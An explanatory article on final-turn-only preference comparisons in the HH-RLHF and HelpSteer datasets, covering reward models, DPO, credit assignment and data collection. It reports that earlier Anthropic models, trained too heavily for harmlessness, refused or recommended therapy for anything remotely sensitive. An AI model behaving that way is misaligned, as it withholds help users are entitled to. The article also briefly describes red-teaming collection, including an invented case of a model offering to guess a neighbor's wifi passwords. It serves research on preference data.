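# Final-turn-only comparisons in the HH-RLHF and HelpSteer multi-turn preference data

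## Background: how human judgments of replies train a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its replies. A developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, collects these judgments, and adjusts the model to produce more of what people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) credits the method with ChatGPT's success and describes it as one part of today's longer training process.

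Anthropic published a well-known collection of such judgments, HH-RLHF, in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company gathered and used it. Between 2023 and 2025, NVIDIA published the HelpSteer series, which contains rated and compared replies. Many of the examples in these datasets contain a conversation of several messages, but the earlier messages are fixed and the judgment concerns only the assistant's last reply. This is a final-turn-only comparison. Lambert reports that it is the normal practice for conversations, although some projects collect a preference at every reply.

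### Conversations and comparison pairs

A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user or the assistant. An assistant turn is called a reply. The context of a reply is everything before it, ending with a user message; papers often call it the prompt. A comparison pair is two replies to the same context, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

In an invented conversation, a user writes that six friends are coming to dinner on Saturday and asks for a menu. The assistant proposes peanut noodles, a cucumber salad and a mango dessert without asking whether any of the guests has an allergy. The user likes the plan and asks for a shopping list, and the assistant writes an accurate one that includes peanut butter. On Saturday the user writes that the sauce is already on the noodles, the guests arrive in an hour, and one of them has just mentioned a peanut allergy.

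Reply A tells the user to keep the noodles away from that guest, cook a separate portion with clean pans and utensils, and check the ingredients with the guest before serving. Reply B suggests rinsing the sauce off one portion. A human judge prefers A, which is reasonable because rinsing leaves traces of peanut behind.

The conversation has six turns, three from the user (x₁, x₂, x₃) and three from the assistant (y₁, y₂, y₃). The first five turns form the context, x. Reply A is the chosen version of y₃, written y⁺, and reply B is the rejected version, y⁻. Much of the trouble started with y₁, which gave a menu without asking a question. But y₁ is part of the context that A and B share, so the judge's choice between them does not rate it.

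### From a judgment to a score

A judgment is a choice between two texts, and training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every reply y in a context x a hidden score r(x, y), and it makes the chance that a person prefers one reply depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

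With equal scores, A's chance of being preferred is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. In general, the chance is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The predicted preference between two replies depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two scoring functions predict the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the context.

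The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's choices reflect a hidden score for each reply, and this assumption can fail. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces the pattern. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) treats Bradley-Terry as the special case of a more general preference model in which a hidden score exists. The assumption seems to hold reasonably well on chat data. Bai and colleagues compared the choice rates that the formula predicts with the choices their workers made. The match was very close for a scoring model trained only on helpfulness judgments, but the predictions were slightly under-confident when harmlessness judgments were added.

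Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers train a second network to estimate them. This reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model) is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. It reads the context and the reply together. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparison pairs:

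Reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the reward model scores reply A one point higher than reply B, the loss on the dinner pair is about 0.31. If it scores A one point lower, the loss is about 1.31. Training therefore raises the score of the reply the human chose relative to the other, with the strongest adjustments on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

### Two ways to train the policy

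The policy is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over replies y given a context x. It writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers train the policy on comparison pairs, either through a reward model or directly.

Reinforcement learning takes the route through the reward model. The training program draws a context from a dataset, the policy writes a reply to it, and the reward model scores the result. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

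r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty exists because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and a policy that drifts too far can get high scores for bad replies. It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice. Bai and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001 and thought it might be wholly unnecessary. The classic algorithm for updating the policy is proximal policy optimization (PPO). At each token, another network, the value function, predicts the reward still to come. PPO compares that prediction with the reward received, then makes tokens more likely where the reward was higher than predicted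 and less likely where it was lower. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one (here, a token's) to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to move the policy further in one update.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, and the policy writes no replies during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective, reward minus KL penalty, whose best policy has a known form: π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities for that context add up to one. Solving this for r expresses the score of a reply through the policy's own probabilities. Put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant drops out, because both replies share the context. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

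DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β log(π / π₀) in place of the score. Its gradient raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the policy ranks the two in the wrong order. But Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall during training, with the rejected one falling further. For the dinner pair, DPO therefore widens the advantage of reply A over reply B at that point in the conversation, relative to the starting model.

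Both methods use the same context, chosen reply and rejected reply as input. The menu and the shopping list appear only in the context.

### Credit for earlier replies

How much that matters depends on how much the earlier replies shaped the outcome. Deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a good or bad result is called the credit assignment problem. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who asked how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They say the mathematical nature of credit is still poorly defined.

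A workable definition of an action's credit, roughly following Zhang (2026) in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, is the average difference in final reward between taking that action and taking an alternative in the same situation, with everything afterwards run under the same rules. For the menu, y₁, the natural alternative is a reply that first asks about allergies, and the difference is probably large. The shopping list's credit is about zero compared with another accurate list, but compared with a list that ends with "does anyone have an allergy?", it looks like a second missed chance to ask. Because credit always depends on the alternative, Zhang wants researchers to declare which one they use.

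Zhang also distinguishes which turn mattered from which tokens within that turn mattered. In standard RLHF, PPO's value function helps assign credit among the tokens of a single reply. Spreading credit over several replies requires defining the task so that earlier replies also count as actions.

One standard description, the contextual bandit, is a decision problem with one action per context and no later consequences. It is named after the slot machine, where each pull starts afresh. The alternative is a multi-step problem called a Markov decision process. In each state the policy takes an action that helps determine the next state, and the goal is to maximize the total reward across all steps. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat this way, with the transcript so far as the state and the next reply as the action.

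| | Contextual bandit | Multi-step decision process |
|---|---|---|
| State | A context from the dataset | The transcript so far, ending with a user message |
| Action | One reply | The next reply, at every assistant turn |
| What follows | Nothing; the next context is a fresh draw | The user's answer, which depends on the reply and is partly random |
| Reward | A score for that reply | A score for the whole conversation, at its end |
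| Dinner example | Pick y₃, with five turns fixed | Pick y₁, then y₂, then y₃ |

Standard RLHF is a contextual bandit problem. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* formalises it this way, with the KL penalty added, and Gao and colleagues describe it as a single-step decision process. Bai and colleagues use multi-step terms, calling each reply a "timestep" and a full conversation a "trajectory", but in the procedure they describe, the policy writes a response to each prompt extracted from the comparison data.

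The multi-step description makes it possible to value a reply for what it leads to. The action value Q(s, y) is the average final reward after giving reply y in state s and then continuing with the current policy. The state value V(s) is the average of Q over the replies the policy might give in that state, and the difference Q(s, y) − V(s) is the advantage of a reply. Someone who scores first replies in isolation may well rate a bare question about allergies below a full menu. The question can still have the higher Q, because Q also depends on the turns that follow. In a bandit there are no later turns, so Q is just the score of the reply.

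Sometimes the simpler description does no harm. *COBALT* (2026) deliberately reduces a multi-step task to a bandit. The task is writing code over several attempts, with a failing test as feedback after an unsuccessful one. The paper justifies this by one-step recoverability, which means that a poor attempt loses only the reward for that attempt and the next one can still succeed. Much of chat is probably like this. If the assistant gets a date wrong and the user corrects it, only one turn is wasted. The dinner example is different, because by the time the user mentions the allergy, the noodles are already spoiled for one guest and no final reply can undo that.

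Describing a conversation as a series of steps also does not determine how much credit each step deserves. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) models customer conversations in which the reward arrives only with an outcome, such as a purchase or a resolved issue, which does not show how much each message contributed. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), rewards at the end of an episode over-credit the last step or under-credit key earlier decisions unless they are handled carefully. Zhang gives the example of a long agent run in which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the one wrong tool call that preceded them at turn three.

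An outcome reward at least covers the whole conversation, but the human judgments in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer cover only the final reply. This raises the question of what a model trained on them learns about the earlier replies.

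## How an HH-RLHF pair is made

In HH-RLHF, the person who judges a reply is also the user in the conversation. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models through a web interface. The worker writes a message, sees two replies, and picks one, and the conversation continues from that reply. The two replies may come from one model or from two, so a single conversation can include replies from several models.

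The task had two versions. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-only task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. The harmlessness data came from red-teaming, in which workers tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful reply.

### One conversation, several pairs

Suppose a worker has the dinner conversation in the helpfulness version. The worker asks for a menu and sees two replies, the menu with peanut noodles and a question about allergies. Allergies aren't on the worker's mind, so the worker picks the menu. Two shopping lists come next, one of which leaves out the cucumbers, and the worker picks the complete one. Then the worker brings up the guest with the allergy and picks reply A over reply B. Each choice becomes a separate comparison pair and takes up one row of the dataset:

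| Row | Context, the same for both replies | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request for a menu | The peanut noodle menu | A question about allergies |
| 2 | Everything up to the request for a shopping list | The complete list | The list without cucumbers |
| 3 | Everything up to the news of the allergy | Reply A, a separate portion | Reply B, rinsed noodles |

Three pairs is slightly below the usual yield. Bai and colleagues put a typical conversation at about four comparisons.

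The "final turn" is the last turn in a row, and a row can stop in the middle of a conversation. The menu is fixed context in rows 2 and 3, but it is the final reply in row 1, where the worker did judge it. HH-RLHF therefore contains many judgments of early replies, each in the row that ends with that reply.

The worker chose the menu over the question before the allergy came up, and nothing later in the conversation changes that label. Row 1 therefore trains a model to prefer the menu, although the question would have served this user better. The dataset has no conversation that continues from the question, because the interface continued only from the reply the worker picked.

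Anthropic encouraged workers to look ahead. Its instructions described a good reply as one that either helps directly or draws out information that makes it easier to help "later on in this conversation". That seems to favor the question about allergies, but Anthropic also warned against needless questions. In one example from the instructions, a user wants to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the assistant asks for a more detailed description of the pets. Anthropic criticized this reply as friendly but indirect, because the assistant doesn't need the description to start helping. A worker with no allergic guest in mind could easily judge the allergy question the same way. The label in row 1 includes the worker's guess about how the rest of the conversation would go.

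### How much the choices can be trusted

Workers also recorded how strongly they preferred one reply. Anthropic discarded every comparison at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength. Workers were told to use the middle of the scale when two replies were about equally good or bad, so some turns probably produced no row. The conversation still continued from one of the two replies, which appears in the context of later rows even though the dataset has no comparison for that turn.

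Early on, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic later sent its priority tasks to a group of around 30. It selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, assuming that people who write interesting messages also judge replies well. It didn't screen them for agreement with other people's choices.

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers preferred the same reply only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They checked about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone could move the figure by about five points either way. They also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, since their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set, but still called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. A single HH-RLHF label is weak evidence about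 which reply was better, and training relies on the average over many labels.

Part of the disagreement may come from unchecked claims. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they found that workers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work.

Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's conversations. The reviewers rated each comparison and the overall quality of the conversation, which final-turn comparisons don't measure. But Anthropic used these reviews to evaluate workers, not to label training data, and they worked badly. Workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between replies gets harder as a conversation gets more sophisticated.

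### The released rows

Each released row has two transcripts, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Both include the whole context, so everything before the final reply appears twice.

One short row begins with a user asking how to make minestrone. In the chosen transcript, the assistant describes a soup of vegetables, often including cabbage or other greens, with meatballs. In the rejected transcript, the assistant suggests starting with some vegetables and asks, "Tomato, celery, cabbage, spinach?" The shared prefix is a single message, the user's question. In the third row of the dinner example, the shared prefix would be five messages long, and the transcripts would diverge at the assistant's third reply. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, includes a real multi-turn pair from the harmlessness half in which only the last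 interaction differs.

The collection took place in three stages, and the models that wrote the replies improved from one to the next:

| Set | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to imitate its own behavior under a prompt of exemplary dialogues | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a preference model picking the best of usually 16 drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
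| Online | Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Nearly all of these models had 52 billion parameters. The same models also wrote the earlier replies, so the contexts differ between stages too. A context from the base set contains replies from an early, fairly weak assistant, and almost all the harmlessness data comes from that set.

The helpfulness comparisons total 118,000. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the released training data, along with 42,000 harmlessness pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues count 160,800 rows for training and 8,552 for testing. At four comparisons per conversation, the training rows would come from about 40,000 conversations.

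The audit also gives an average of 2.3 turns per context, which makes sense if a "turn" means a user message together with any answer to it. A conversation with four comparisons produces contexts with one, two, three and four user messages, which average 2.5. Most rows therefore come from early in a conversation, and a large share of them have no earlier assistant replies that could receive credit.

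### Linking rows from the same conversation

To study whole conversations, a researcher has to put the rows back together, which is awkward because the release has no conversation number to connect the menu row with the allergy row. *Value Imprint* (2024) audits the human values in RLHF datasets, including Anthropic's. Its datasheet has a question about explicit relationships between examples, and the answer mentions only the chosen and rejected columns.

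A program can link rows from the same conversation by comparing their text. In the helpfulness data, the context of row 2 should be the context of row 1, followed by the reply chosen in row 1 and a new user message. The program can therefore search for contexts that begin with the whole chosen transcript of another row and chain those rows together. If Anthropic dropped a comparison because the preference was too weak, the chain has a gap, but the program can still link the rows on either side because the later context begins with the earlier chosen transcript.

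Such matching would recover many conversations, though probably not all. Two workers may open with the same question and get the same answer, which would create a false link. Rows from one conversation may also be split between the training and test data. No published audit seems to report how many rows can be linked this way.

### Rows that break the pattern

Some rows contain no usable comparison. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) cleaned HH-RLHF before testing reward models on it. They examined 76,256 training pairs, less than half of the full training set, and found 548 with identical replies and 54 with one empty reply, together about 0.8%. If the rest is similar, the full training set contains around 1,150 identical pairs.

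Pairs with two identical replies do little harm. The reward model gives the same text the same score, so the score difference is always zero, the loss stays at −log σ(0), or about 0.69, and the gradient is zero. The same holds for DPO. A pair with one empty reply does produce a gradient, but it can only teach the model that some text is better than none, or the reverse if the empty reply is labeled "chosen". Liu and colleagues removed both kinds of pair.

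The speaker labels also contain errors. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) reports that some turns in the helpfulness data have two speaker labels in a row, such as a user label followed directly by an assistant label. The researchers kept only the first label. In one released row, about dry cleaning, the assistant's reply opens with the user label. These errors matter because training code commonly uses the speaker labels to locate the final reply.

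During the online stage, some workers could edit one of the two replies. When they did, Anthropic stored the edited version as the better reply and the original as the worse one, instead of the worker's choice between the two model replies. These pairs look like the others, but a person wrote part of the chosen reply, and both replies are versions of the same text. They make up less than 10% of the online data, so at most about 2,200 pairs.

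A pair whose transcripts differ before the last reply would be the most important irregularity for final-turn-only training. The judgment would cover more than one assistant turn, and code that assumes a common context would cut at least one of the transcripts in the wrong place. There seems to be no published count of these pairs. The interface Bai and colleagues describe should not produce any, since both replies always answer the same history. They could still arise from errors in exporting the data, or from a model that continued past its own reply and wrote the user's next message. A program could count them by checking whether the two transcripts first differ before the last assistant label.

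### Harmlessness conversations follow the worse reply

In the harmlessness data, workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the released rows label the less harmful one "chosen". Picking the worse reply gives the same information about the pair as picking the better one. The choice does affect the rest of the conversation, which continued from the more harmful reply.

In an invented example, a red-teaming worker asks a model for help getting onto a neighbor's wireless network. One reply refuses, and the other offers to go through common passwords. The worker picks the offer, but the resulting row labels the refusal as chosen and the offer as rejected. The conversation continues from the offer, so when the worker asks which password to try first, both of the next replies follow a transcript in which the model has already agreed to help.

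The context of the second row therefore contains the reply that lost in the first row, whereas in the helpfulness data the context contains the winning replies. Bai and colleagues describe helpfulness conversations as going "up" in desirability and harmlessness conversations as going "down". A program that links harmlessness rows by their text has to look for the rejected reply in the later context instead of the chosen one. The later row doesn't mark the offer as a previously rejected reply.

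Anthropic chose this procedure so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models, which was useful for other research on harmful behavior. But the resulting data showed models what to avoid and gave little guidance on what to do instead. Bai and colleagues write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like. They had in mind a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it.

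"Never" is probably too strong. A model could change course in the middle of a conversation, and the better reply should then have been labeled "chosen" as usual. Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers say only that they rarely collected data on responding well to harmful requests. But the procedure made such examples less likely, because when one reply handled a request well and the other went along with it, the conversation continued from the latter.

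The effects showed up in training, where earlier versions of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" probably earned a very good harmlessness score, and it is much easier to learn than a useful reply.

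Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how good the winning replies in the harmlessness half actually are. They drew a random 10% of them, about 4,200, and sorted these by hand:

| Chosen reply | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question, or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

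So in more than four cases out of ten, neither reply was harmless. This fits Bai and colleagues' account, but it can't show how much of the problem comes from continuing conversations from the worse reply. The shares combine first turns with later ones, and nearly all of this data comes from the early base model, which may have handled harmful requests badly from the first message. Comparing first-turn rows with later rows would help separate the two causes.

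As a partial fix, Anthropic used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For future data, Bai and colleagues propose having workers choose the best possible response to a harmful request and continue from there, and they recommend the same to others who want to train harmless chat models. The pairs would keep the same form, but later contexts would show an assistant that had handled the request well so far, and models could learn how to keep that up under pressure. However, in early trials, workers who had to both provoke harmful behavior and pick the least harmful reply sometimes got confused, which led to errors in the data. Bai and colleagues say the task would need clearer instructions.

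### Reward-model accuracy by turn

Bai and colleagues tested whether a reward model gets worse as conversations go on, as it should if long contexts make the final reply harder to judge. They used a large held-out set and counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the higher score to the reply labeled "chosen". Accuracy was somewhat higher on the first exchange of a conversation and almost constant after that.

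Reply quality seems to make a clearer difference. The preference model that Anthropic trained on all three sets was right on 74% of test pairs from the base set, 70% from rejection sampling and 67% from the online stage. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart.

The flat curve is good news for anyone who uses these pairs to rank final replies, because a judgment made in the fourth exchange is about as predictable as one made in the second. It is less clear whether the reward model makes much use of the earlier conversation. It may use the context well, or the two final replies may often differ in ways visible without it, such as when one is clear and the other confused. Removing the context from the test pairs and measuring accuracy again would distinguish these possibilities.

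In either case, the test measures how well the model ranks two replies to the same history. In the dinner example, a reward model counts as correct if it prefers the separate portion to the rinsed noodles. It would also count as correct if it preferred the menu to the allergy question, because the worker chose the menu at the time.

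## How HelpSteer collects judgments of the final reply

HelpSteer's annotators read a conversation that is already written and judge possible next replies, whereas the HH-RLHF workers wrote the user's messages themselves. NVIDIA can therefore use questions that real people asked ChatGPT, but someone has to supply the assistant's side of each conversation.

The series consists of several releases, and Zhilin Wang is the first author of the paper on each one.

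| Release | Contexts | Form of judgment | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (2023) | One user message each | Scores from 0 to 4 on five attributes | 37,120 rated replies to 10,459 prompts |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 29% have several turns | Scores from 0 to 4 on the same attributes | 21,362 rated replies to 10,681 prompts |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Taken from HelpSteer2 | Preference between two replies, from −3 to 3 | 7,118 pairs |
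| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | "Many" have several turns | Preference between two replies, from −3 to 3 | 40,476 pairs |

The first release, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), has no earlier replies because each prompt is a single message. One of NVIDIA's own models generated four replies to each prompt. Annotators scored every reply separately, partly to save work, since four replies need four ratings but form six pairs.

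### Ratings in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the second release, added multi-turn conversations. For each context, annotators scored two replies, always from different sources, one after the other, which helped them keep their scores consistent. Most replies came from several generations of NVIDIA's models, about 8% from the open model Mixtral, and about 6% from human writers.

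At least three annotators scored each sample. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, NVIDIA recruited two more. Samples averaged 3.41 annotators, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra pair.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

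| Attribute | What annotators scored | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall quality | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | True and complete | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | Clear and consistent | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | How advanced the language is | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | Length, given what the user asked for | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Some of the improvement in agreement came from clearer instructions and from removing unreliable annotators. But NVIDIA also kept only the three scores that agreed most, then dropped about 10% of the samples because the annotators still differed too much on helpfulness. In total, about half of all annotations were excluded from the dataset. The final agreement figures cover only annotations selected for agreement, so two new annotators would probably agree less.

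Annotators initially agreed least on coherence. NVIDIA had to clarify, among other points, whether coherence should take previous turns into account. The published definition covers only whether a reply is clear and consistent with itself. Agreement was probably also low because the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all scores are the same.

### Where the earlier replies come from

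More than 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. NVIDIA kept the users' messages but deleted ChatGPT's replies, because the terms of use might restrict training other models on them. For multi-turn conversations, it replaced the deleted replies with newly generated ones, which are the earlier assistant turns that annotators see.

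A chat model that answers one message at a time would fill the gaps badly. The user's second message was a reaction to ChatGPT's first reply, and a new reply may not contain whatever the user was reacting to. NVIDIA therefore built a model whose input includes the user's later messages. Wang and colleagues describe the process in detail:

1. NVIDIA started with a 22-billion-parameter model from its Nemotron-3 family and trained it to follow instructions on 128,000 samples.
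2. It then trained the model on HH-RLHF conversations in an unusual layout. The first message lists everything the user will say, with the assistant's replies hidden, and asks the model to fill them in so that the whole conversation is coherent. The user then repeats the messages one at a time. The model still reads from left to right, but it has already read the user's later messages when it writes its first reply.
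3. The results were not good enough, so NVIDIA continued with PPO. The reward model for this step learned from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset in which conversations branch. The preferred reply was the one on the branch that the rest of the conversation came from, and the rejected reply was another answer to the same history.
4. For each gap, NVIDIA sampled 16 candidate replies and ranked them in three ways. The candidate with the best average rank went into the conversation, and the process moved on to the next gap.

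One ranking used the reward model from the PPO step, which favors replies that are consistent with the whole conversation. Another used a reward model trained on HH-RLHF comparisons, which favors replies that are generally helpful and safe. The remaining ranking came from a language model trained to write user messages. For a candidate reply yᵢ, its score was

log p( xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ, yᵢ )

where xᵢ₊₁ is the message the user actually sent next. A candidate ranks high if it makes that message likely. Two of the three rankings thus reward a reply for fitting a future that is already known, and only the HH-RLHF ranking is about quality.

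In an example from the paper, a user wants to calm the nerves of an acquaintance, Dana, who is about to resign. The filler reply recommends listening and being supportive, and suggests trying humor. The user then asks for a joke about people resigning. The suggestion of humor leads naturally to that request, whether or not it is good advice for Dana.

Later messages can also reveal that the assistant asked a question. In one HH-RLHF conversation that NVIDIA used for training, about a ski trip, the assistant asks whether the user knows anything about skiing or snowboarding, and the user replies, "No, I'm a beginner." A model that has this answer in its input can work out which question to ask. If the next message doesn't answer a question, a reply that asks one fits poorly and will tend to lose to a direct reply.

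In the dinner conversation, this method would probably reproduce the original mistake. If the first reply had asked about allergies, the user's two later messages would be very unlikely. A menu with peanut noodles fits both messages, so it should rank high in two of the rankings, regardless of how the HH-RLHF reward model scores it.

Wang and colleagues state that they wanted a coherent conversation rather than the best reply at each turn. They inspected several completed conversations and found most coherent, although some contained contradictions or unhelpful replies. They did not consider this a major problem, because annotators can judge a final reply even after a poor conversation. That seems right for a dataset of final-turn judgments, but it makes the filler replies poor examples for a model to imitate.

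The paper doesn't give the number of filler replies, but the number can be estimated from its averages. HelpSteer2 contexts have 2.83 turns on average. If this counts messages from both sides, the multi-turn contexts have about seven messages each, roughly four from the user and three from the assistant. The dataset would then contain about 9,800 unscored filler replies, in addition to the 21,362 replies that annotators scored.

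Annotators gave slightly lower helpfulness scores to replies in longer conversations. The correlation is −0.05, so the number of turns accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models are worse at follow-up replies than at first replies. Awkward filler replies could also lower the scores, because the model that writes the final reply has to continue a conversation that another model wrote.

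### Instructions for judging the last reply

HelpSteer2's guidelines tell annotators to evaluate each reply in the context of the conversation but to judge "only the final model turn". If the conversation begins nonsensically, they should judge how well the final reply handles this.

In the dinner conversation, an annotator would read all five earlier messages and then score reply A and reply B. The annotator might notice that the assistant should have asked about allergies before proposing peanut noodles, but the form has no place to record this. Lowering the scores of A and B because of the menu would go against the instructions, since the menu was proposed in an earlier message. A final reply that recovers well from a bad start can therefore get full marks.

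The guidelines also state that "it is okay to assume that the conversation may continue further", and that the best reply is sometimes a clarifying question instead of a direct attempt at the task. Without this guidance, an annotator could reasonably give a clarifying question a low score for leaving the task undone.

The clause applies only to the reply being judged. If a HelpSteer2 sample contained only the request for a menu, an annotator could give the question about allergies a 4 for helpfulness. When the sample also includes the later turns about the shopping list and the allergy, the first reply only serves as context, and annotators are not asked whether a question would have been better there.

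### Preferences between the same replies

While scoring the HelpSteer2 replies, annotators also stated which of the two they preferred, and NVIDIA published these judgments a few months later. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe the scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. It runs from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with −1 and 1 meaning slightly better. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could mark both replies as invalid. They also wrote a justification for each choice.

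NVIDIA had already built DPO pairs from the HelpSteer2 scores by labeling the reply with the higher helpfulness score "chosen" and discarding ties, which produced 7,221 training pairs. Direct preferences add detail to these scores, because annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

NVIDIA gave each pair one label by averaging the three most similar preferences and rounding the result. It dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, preferences of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. NVIDIA also excluded another 22% of the pairs because their preferences averaged out to zero, leaving 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

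Filtering raised agreement in this dataset. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after NVIDIA selected the most similar preferences and removed the pairs with a wide spread, and 0.878 after NVIDIA also removed the pairs that averaged zero. All three figures come from the same round of annotation.

The ranking guidelines give first priority to following the instructions in the prompt, then to correctness, formatting and clarity. This order can conflict with the clause about clarifying questions. If a user asks for a menu, an annotator who applies the ranking strictly would prefer a reply that provides one over a reply that asks a question. The clause permits the opposite choice, but the annotator must decide when a question is worth the delay.

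### HelpSteer3-Preference

The 2025 release is more than four times as large and covers more kinds of task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the samples are general requests, 22% involve code, 20% are in languages other than English and 12% concern STEM subjects. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Agreement after filtering was 0.890. The release includes pairs with an overall preference of zero, but NVIDIA leaves them out when it trains reward models.

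NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published the share of samples with several turns. On the dataset's catalog page, *HelpSteer 3*, NVIDIA says only that there are "many". Contexts average 3.5 turns, compared with 2.8 in HelpSteer2-Preference. If the multi-turn conversations are about as long as those in HelpSteer2, they make up roughly 40% of the samples, but a smaller number of longer conversations would give the same average. Counting the rows whose context has more than one message would give the exact share.

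The user messages come from ShareGPT and from WildChat, a larger collection of ChatGPT conversations. NVIDIA again removed ChatGPT's replies, but this time the models that wrote the final replies also wrote the earlier ones (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3*). These 17 models ranged from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to a Nemotron model with 340 billion. *HelpSteer3* doesn't describe a special model with access to the user's later messages or a ranking of candidate replies, so NVIDIA probably dropped both.

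Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes produces unnatural conversations. They checked about a hundred conversations before annotation began and judged the problem rare enough to accept. They also suggest that odd conversations may teach models to handle ambiguous requests and users' mistakes.

The row that NVIDIA prints as its multi-turn example has this problem. The user wants a Python program that assigns tasks with a complexity above x to programmer A and tasks below x to programmer B. The filler reply also gives B tasks with a complexity of exactly x, which is wrong. The user then asks the assistant to change "<=" to "<" in a quoted line that appears nowhere else in the conversation. The line presumably comes from the deleted ChatGPT reply, which must have contained the same mistake.

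One of the two final replies corrects the filler reply's code and returns the whole program, while the other returns only a corrected version of the line the user quoted. All three annotators preferred the full program by two points. Their choice is sensible, and the correction makes the code give the right answer for both of the user's examples. But the dataset records only that one repair was better than the other. It has no judgment of the reply that introduced the error, although that reply ignored a clear instruction from the user.

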